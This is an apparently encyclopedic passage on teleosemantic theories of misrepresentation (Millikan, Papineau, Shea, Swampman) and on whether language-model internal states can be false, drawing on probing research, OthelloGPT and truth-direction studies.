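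This offers an answer to Moore's question of how a false belief is connected with one missing fact rather than another. Othello wants to punish a wife who loves another man, and he kills Desdemona because he believes she loves Cassio. Killing her would achieve what he wanted only if she did love Cassio. It fails because she doesn't, but the condition for its success is clear whether or not it holds.

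Succeeding means getting what one wants, so the theory needs an account of what people want. David Papineau explains this in terms of functions. A desire counts as a desire for food because selection or learning favoured it for leading people to get food. If a belief leads me to the fridge when I want food, it is the belief that there is food in the fridge, since this is what would guarantee that going there satisfies my desire.

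But going to the fridge also depends on my beliefs about where the fridge is and whether I can walk. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs, then compares sets to find out what each belief contributes. John Perry pointed out that my action also succeeds only if gravity stays roughly as it is and there is enough oxygen, and I may have no beliefs about either. All my beliefs could therefore be true and my action could still fail, so Papineau's rule needs a further change. Philosophers disagree about what that change should be.

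It can also be unclear what a desire is for. The desire for food leads people to eat, and eating provides nutrients that help them survive. Papineau replied that the content is the most immediate effect that the desire itself is responsible for, but critics doubt that this settles every case.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions with information. On his theory, a system has representations if it meets three conditions. It must reliably produce certain outcomes from different inputs and in different circumstances, natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must explain why it produces them, and it must produce them through inner states that stand in useful relations to the world. A plant just qualifies if it closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes, but not if it responds to temperature alone.

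The useful relation may be correlation, as between HORSE and horses, or a match in structure, as between a map and a town. An animal might find its way home using inner states whose connections mirror the distances between places. Wittgenstein also explained representation by shared structure, but structures match too easily for that to be enough, so Shea requires that the match help explain how the animal gets home. If two inner states are close together but the places they represent are far apart, the animal has misrepresented the distance. However, his theory fixes content in much the same way as Millikan's and Papineau's, so it may also have trouble with the healthy fly and the absent crow.

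### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him in a swamp and that, by coincidence, nearby particles came together to form an exact copy of him. This *Swampman* walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions depend on history, nothing in his brain has a function, so on most versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs and can't be mistaken, even about what day it is.

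Many people find this incredible, but defenders of teleosemantics can try to weaken the intuition. In our experience, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection or design, so we naturally assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing, even though he is an accident. Ryder also points out that Swampman has never had any contact with Davidson's mother, and few would insist that he can think about her. Perhaps he can't think about horses either.

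Millikan and Neander compare their theories with the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine water made of something else, but it doesn't follow that such water is possible. In the same way, they say, we can imagine Swampman with beliefs although he couldn't have any. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, and that imaginary creatures are irrelevant to it.

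Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been real creatures like Swampman. A mutation must once have given an animal a new inner state that responded to something important, say snakes, and made it flee. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way. On the historical theory, the state represented snakes in the offspring but not in the parent, because it had a history of selection only in the offspring. This is a good reply to Papineau, although it is much easier to deny one ancient animal a single crude representation than to deny Swampman every thought.

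Those who say that the first animal did represent snakes also have to explain what made its new state represent snakes rather than snakes or sticks. The state would presumably have responded to some sticks too, and it had no history that could determine what it represented. Peters accepts that his argument creates a need for another solution. Bence Nanay has proposed one, on which a trait's function is whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, whether or not it did so in the past. Since fleeing from snakes would help the animal and fleeing from sticks wouldn't, Nanay can count the response to a stick as an error, for Swampman too. But other philosophers have heavily criticised his theory of functions.

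### Can functions give us truth?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that functions give the inner states of simple creatures any content. They accept that natural selection explains how a frog's inner states keep track of flies and guide its tongue. But in their view, a state can keep track of something without representing things as being a certain way, which it must do to be true or false. They call the difficulty of explaining how tracking could give rise to content the "Hard Problem of Content", and they think that only creatures with suitable social practices have contentful thoughts.

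Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, agree that adding a function to a correlation isn't enough for truth. They argue that Millikan instead appeals to how the frog's visual system and its prey-catching mechanism evolved together, which determines what the signal between them is *supposed* to correspond to. The signal is true if it occurs when there is a fly and false if it occurs because of a shadow, and its truth or falsity explains why the frog does or doesn't get fed. Hutto and Myin agree about how the frog works, so their disagreement with Mann and Pain may only be about whether to call this "truth".

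John Haugeland had a more specific objection. He imagined insect-eating birds living among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and the birds have come to avoid yellow butterflies. Their yellow-detecting mechanism also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, found on butterflies that are good to eat. Haugeland thought we couldn't say that the whole species mistakes these stripes for yellow. We can say on biological grounds that one bird is abnormal, but not that all normal birds are wrong. The objection is effective against a theory on which a state represents whatever sets it off in normal birds. It is less effective against Millikan. Avoiding an edible butterfly doesn't protect a bird from poison, so on her theory the state is false on that occasion, however many birds share it, although the error is about the poison rather than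 the colour.

Hutto and Myin also require content to present things in a particular way, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet differently. Mann and Pain reply that teleosemantics doesn't have to meet this requirement, and that Millikan can solve Frege's puzzles without it. Their reply is reasonable for a frog's representations, but Millikan still has to explain how an astronomer can believe something about the morning star and deny it of the evening star when the two inner names represent the same thing.

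Tyler Burge complains that teleosemantics finds representations even in plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing. Peter Schulte has suggested limiting representation to creatures with *constancy mechanisms*, like the one that lets us see a friend walking away as staying the same size. He also uses these mechanisms to explain why perception represents distant objects. Garson (2019) replies in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that a central part of that explanation is a narrower version of Dretske's 1986 proposal, and that Schulte doesn't argue for narrowing it.

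### Misapplied concepts and false beliefs

Most of these theories explain how someone can apply a single concept to the wrong thing. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Robert Cummins calls the paper the *target* of your representation. You have misrepresented it because your state CAT has the content *cat*, and the paper isn't a cat. This resembles Plato's account of false statements, in which a speaker picks out a thing and says something of it that is different from what is true of it. A theory of content explains what CAT means, but we need a further theory to explain what made the paper its target.

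Othello, by contrast, goes wrong only in how he combines Desdemona, loving and Cassio. If his inner sentence has a part for each, all three parts may be working as they should. So a theory that gives contents to the parts must also give a rule for combining them and explain what makes that rule right. It must explain, for example, why Othello's arrangement of the parts means that Desdemona loves Cassio and not that she doesn't. Selection could in principle explain this too, if inner sentences arranged this way guided our ancestors' actions successfully when the first person named loved the second.

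Papineau starts with whole beliefs rather than their parts, because Ramsey's rule applies to whole beliefs. He therefore has trouble explaining how attitudes that nobody has had before get their content. John may want to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, but that desire has no history of selection. Papineau can reply that concepts get their contents from the older beliefs and desires in which they occur, and that people can then combine those concepts in new ways. He would need to say which attitudes get their content directly from selection and which get it from their parts.

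Millikan's example of the honeybee dance suggests how the two approaches might fit together. The length and direction of part of the dance signal the distance and direction of nectar to other bees. Bees have evolved a general way of responding to such dances, which gives content even to a dance no bee has performed before. If there is no nectar at that distance in that direction, the whole dance is false, although nothing is wrong with the bee's signs for distance and direction. Othello's belief is false in much the same way. But bees can't say that there is no nectar, or that if there is nectar in the north there is none in the south. No one has yet convincingly extended the account to everything people can believe.

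In its 2022 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judged that no naturalistic theory had made it clear how we think about democracy, quarks or even carburettors. Quarks are everywhere, so our ancestors can't have benefited from locating them. Millikan replies that selection works on our ways of learning and needn't work on each concept separately. A face-recognition mechanism has the general job of helping us recognise individuals, and once it has learned your face, it has the more specific job of recognising you.

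One could say something similar about Vulcan. Le Verrier had learned to use inner names to keep track of planets, so when he introduced a new one, its function was to keep track of a planet. The name could never do this, since there was no such planet, but it could still have that function, just as a defective heart has the function of pumping blood. That would explain why the empty part of his thought was a name for a planet, but not why it was a name for Vulcan rather than some other nonexistent planet, unless his beliefs about Mercury's orbit also helped give the name its function.

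## Whether the internal states of language models can be false

If learning can give a brain state a function, training might give a function to a state of an artificial neural network. Philosophers have therefore begun to ask about language models, as they do about frogs, whether any of their internal states represent something and whether those states can misrepresent it.

A *language model* is a computer program that predicts text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in" to explain how one works. The model turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called *layers*, in which each word's list can take in information from earlier words. From the last word's final list, it calculates how probable each possible next word is. It should give "Louisiana"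 a much higher probability than "banana". During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*, and they are the nearest thing in a language model to a passing state of a brain.

Researchers test what information a model's activations carry by using a *probe*, a small classifier trained separately from the model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of testing whether a layer distinguishes English from French. Researchers record the layer's activations for many texts, label each text with its language, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but if it fails, they may still carry it in a form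 too complicated for the probe to detect. Researchers keep probes simple because a very powerful one might compute something that the model itself can't.

### False outputs and false states

A model can produce a false sentence without being in a false state. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a model continuing a text in the style of somebody who is bad at geography. The model might first correctly represent which city is the capital of which country and then change the answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a model has a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, but not if its answers vary with the wording of the question. This is a reasonable first test, but it is indirect, since a model might repeat a mistake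 only because it is common in the training text.

Several philosophers have therefore proposed conditions on the internal states themselves. According to Yetman, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must in principle be able to misrepresent the property.

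The first condition concerns *mutual information*, which is how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose that a square on a board is black half the time and white half the time, and that an internal state matches its colour nine times in ten, whichever colour it is. The uncertainty about the colour is 1 bit, and about 0.47 bits remain once we know the state. The state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the colour, even though it fails to match one time in ten. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that information in Dretske's sense would rule out such mismatches. But a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because the state might represent something other than the square's colour.

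Yetman accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but rejects the third. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain why a system fails, and Yetman objects that it need not. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly still works for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map misleads a driver who always holds it the wrong way round. The examples show that a false representation need not cause failure, but not that a state can represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The third condition is the important one for false belief, although, as Chalmers says, it is more a test for theories of content than part of an explanation of content.

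Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more, because they are interested in belief. They are looking for something inside a model that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps to determine the output. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on settled questions that the model's training should have covered.
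- *Coherence*: they fit together logically and don't change when somebody rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of mark works for every subject, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the marks in producing text.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on easy questions, so their theory still allows for false beliefs. We would begin to interpret a foreign speaker in much the same way, by assuming that he is right about whether it's raining. Once a method has worked on easy questions, Herrmann and Levinstein hope to use it to find false beliefs elsewhere.

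Chalmers describes a case in which coherence helps us judge whether a model has a false belief. After researchers altered one layer of the language model GPT-J, it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and recommended flying there to see it. But it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete that sentence too, so the alteration seems to have produced something much narrower than a belief.

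### A model of a board game

The best-studied internal states of this kind belong to a model of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show whose disc is on a given square.

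In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, written only as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, it predicted legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. They then trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still predicted legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games, so Yetman argues that it can't have been relying on a memorised table of games.

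Li and colleagues also found that probes could predict what was on each square from the activations. When they changed the activations to correspond to, say, a white disc on e4 instead of a black one, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. This change in predictions is good evidence that the model uses these states, whereas the probes alone would have shown only a correlation.

Later work corrected the account of what the states represent. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a very simple probe is enough if it looks for discs belonging to the player whose turn it is, rather than for black or white discs. A white disc belongs to the current player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so anyone who took the state to mean "white" would wrongly judge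 it mistaken on every second turn.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its record of the board and then using that record to predict legal moves. The result also holds for other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that didn't need labelled boards.

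At the start of the game, White has discs on d4 and e5, and Black has discs on d5 and e4. Black plays d3, which traps the disc on d4 and turns it black. The model would have the board wrong if its record still marked d4 as White's.

| Disc on d4 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black (the actual board) | c3, c5, e3 |
| White (the mistaken record) | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 |

Comparing a probe's result with the model's predictions can distinguish a false state from a faulty use of a true one, and both from a faulty probe. Suppose a probe finds d4 marked as White's when it is Black's. If the model also predicts d2, d6 and f4 and leaves out c3, the best explanation is that it has a false record of the board and is using it correctly. If the predictions fit the actual board instead, the probe has probably misread the activations. If the probe's result is right but the predictions are wrong, the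 fault lies in how the model uses its record.

Li and colleagues deliberately produced false states by altering the model's activations so that they no longer matched the moves it had received. This seems enough to meet Harding's third condition. The game is an especially favourable case, though, because the moves completely determine the board position, and whether a move is legal depends on that position, not on how often people play the move.

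### True, or widely asserted?

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", and obtained impressive accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained "not". Yetman reports that in their own tests on a model called LLaMA, probes were between 72 and 97 per cent accurate on the original sentences, but some did worse than chance on the negated versions. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences, so those probes had not detected truth.

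More recent work suggests that the result depends on which layer of the model is probed. Tests in the style of *Probing Classifiers* often report a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on the negations. The probes were nearly perfect on the original facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on the negations. Probes in the middle layers handled negations well.

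A model of activations by Lennart Bürger and colleagues shows how a probe can be exactly backwards. In simplified notation,

activation = *m* + *tG* + *tpP*.

Here *m* is an average for the topic, *t* is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. *G* and *P* are directions in the space of activations. Without "not", true and false sentences differ along *G* + *P*, so a simple probe trained on them learns that direction. With "not", they differ along *G* − *P*. How well the probe separates them then depends on

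(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = |*G*|² − |*P*|².

If *P* is longer than *G*, this is negative, and the probe labels true negated sentences false and false ones true. That would explain the scores near 0 in the early layers. If *G* is longer, the probe labels negated sentences correctly.

One can avoid the problem by training on both kinds of sentence and keeping only *G*. *Social Priors* (2026) did this for Qwen3-32B with four sets of 354 sentences: facts about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. The resulting probe scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new sentences in each of 15 models. But when only 1 per cent of false sentences were allowed to pass as true, it typically recognised only half of the true ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already questioned whether probes had caused the earlier failures, and proposed that the failures depended more on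 which language model one tested.

These results answer the original objection about "not", but they don't establish what the probes detect. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that training sentences have to be settled facts, and that among such sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and believed by most Westerners. This is the disjunction problem again, since a state that goes with truth in every example may represent "true or widely asserted". Negations help a little, because a sentence like "Lisbon is not the capital of Peru" is true although hardly anyone has written it, so a probe that classifies it correctly isn't just detecting common sentences. But the sentence follows from what people widely assert, and a probe that detected only whether a sentence follows from widely asserted claims would also classify it correctly.

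Popular misconceptions would be a better test, because they are widely asserted and false. However, researchers can label a misconception false only if someone has already discovered the error, so "true" would still coincide with "accepted by experts". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise Fodor's problem for machine learning in general and report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of accidental correlations grows with model size.

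Detecting truth is also different from detecting belief. If a probe's results matched the facts perfectly on every subject, either the model would have no false beliefs or the probe would not be detecting its beliefs. *Social Priors* is useful here because it used models adapted so that each held one of four rival descriptions of a "world" to be true and the other three false. A probe for belief should rate a model's own description as true, whether or not it is, and the negation of that description as false.

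### Who lives where, and who loves whom

The order problem also arises for language models. If probes find representations of Desdemona, loving and Cassio in a model's activations, the model may be representing Desdemona as loving Cassio or Cassio as loving Desdemona. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, which might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

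The difficulty is easy to state for lists of numbers. If a model represented a board by adding together a list for each square and a list for each owner, then

(*d3* + *mine*) + (*e4* + *yours*) = (*d3* + *yours*) + (*e4* + *mine*),

and nothing would show who owned which square. One remedy is to multiply instead, combining each number in the list for a square with each number in the list for its owner. The sum of the products for *d3*-*mine* and *e4*-*yours* then differs from the sum for *d3*-*yours* and *e4*-*mine*. This is called a *tensor product*, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes* applies the idea to the Othello model, where squares and colours are distinct concepts.

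Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how ordinary language models bind such pairs. According to Chalmers, they found that when a model binds two items, such as Greg and Italy, the activations for those items share values in a special part of the activation space. In later work, Feng and colleagues used this to build probes for whole propositions. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. From a text about several people, the method can produce a list of claims such as *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. Earlier methods needed a separate probe for each proposition, as when Belinda Li and colleagues tested whether a model represented a key as being in a chest.

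This resembles the view that Othello has an inner sentence with parts. The shared values can connect the model's representations of Greg and Italy even if Greg lives in France. But living in a country is an easy case, because a country can't live in a person, so only one order is possible. Russell relied on relations of this kind in 1913. For loving, a shared value isn't enough, because sharing has no direction. The model would also have to mark either Desdemona or Cassio as the lover, and a probe would have to detect that mark.

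Chalmers thinks researchers should aim to explain AI systems in terms of the systems' attitudes to propositions. Concepts aren't enough, for the reason just given, and neither are propositions without attitudes. A system that represents a war as having started may be treating this as a fact, a goal or a supposition, and each would lead it to act differently. If no war has started, the system has a false belief only if it is treating the war as a fact. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals, judgments and probabilities. He admits that existing methods are far from producing one. Even the propositional probes work only for a few prearranged kinds of claim, and probes in general reveal states that resemble beliefs but none that obviously resemble goals.

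One objection to Chalmers's proposal is that we could predict everything a system does from its calculations alone. Chalmers replies that such an explanation would be too complicated for people to follow and would leave out both the system's reasons and what different cases have in common. To those who say that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs, he offers "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it registers a temperature. This makes his proposal easier to accept but leaves open whether a model can believe falsely in the way Othello does. The proposal also doesn't commit him to Frege's view of propositions, since he allows contents to be sets of possible worlds or map-like structures.

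### Does training connect these states with the world?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders. The islanders use "coconut" to talk about coconuts, but the octopus has never come across one, so it has nothing to connect the signal with. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position. If so, the model's states might be wrong about which words come next, but not about coconuts.

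Others reply that a model's states can match the structure of the world without direct contact with it. For example, in models trained on text, the activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and probes can recover the locations of places and the dates of events. Williams warns that the use of colour words has a similar structure too. So the activations might represent facts about words, and match the colours only as a side effect.

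Williams therefore applies Shea's condition that the match must help to explain the system's success. To meet it, the model's calculations must respond to the relations between its states, and there is some evidence that they do. In one experiment, a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to its activations. When researchers added the same list while the model was processing China or Somalia, it moved towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

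Whether the match explains the model's success depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" gives a false answer. But if its task is only to predict what people write, it succeeds, because most people still write "Warsaw". A state that leads the model to this answer is false if the state's function is to track capitals, but correct if its function is to track what people write.

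Williams uses a model's training to decide which of these functions it has, much as Millikan uses natural selection. The first stage rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Many models then go through a second stage in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Williams argues that this stage favours true answers *because* they are true, and so can give a model the function of getting the facts right.

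This is the most promising way to give such states a function, but it makes the second stage sound more reliable than it is. Raters reward what they think is true. If they haven't heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw", so training may have selected for answers that raters accept. This is another case of the disjunction problem. A defender could answer that raters usually form their opinions in response to the facts. Training could also avoid relying on opinion in some subjects, for instance by having a program check the answers to sums.

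The first stage doesn't rule out states about the world either. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is a mistake to infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal itself. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and tracking many truths helps them do so. In the same way, a model might track capitals because this helps it predict what people write. Williams agrees this is possible, but points out a model could also rely directly on which words occur together.

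Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They discuss Jumbly Grindrod's argument that models produce words by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and the world, so their output has truth conditions on Millikan's theory. They reply that, even if this is right, it doesn't show that the models have mental states. The reply is fair, but a state may not have to be mental to be false, since a bee's dance can be false on the same theory.

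All this concerns text-only models. Williams accepts that a model that also receives images or controls a robot has tasks that plainly involve the world, so the octopus is a poor comparison for it.

Williams proposes an experiment for text-only models. The structure of the facts can differ from the structure of the words, since "Sydney" may well occur with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit first one structure more closely, then the other, and compare how much each adjustment improves its performance. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023, pushing activations for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' real locations. The models became much worse at identifying the cities' countries. But Chen and colleagues did not try the corresponding change for word patterns. They also counted true answers as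 successes, although on Williams's account they should have judged the models by how probable their answers were, because the models had been trained only to predict text.
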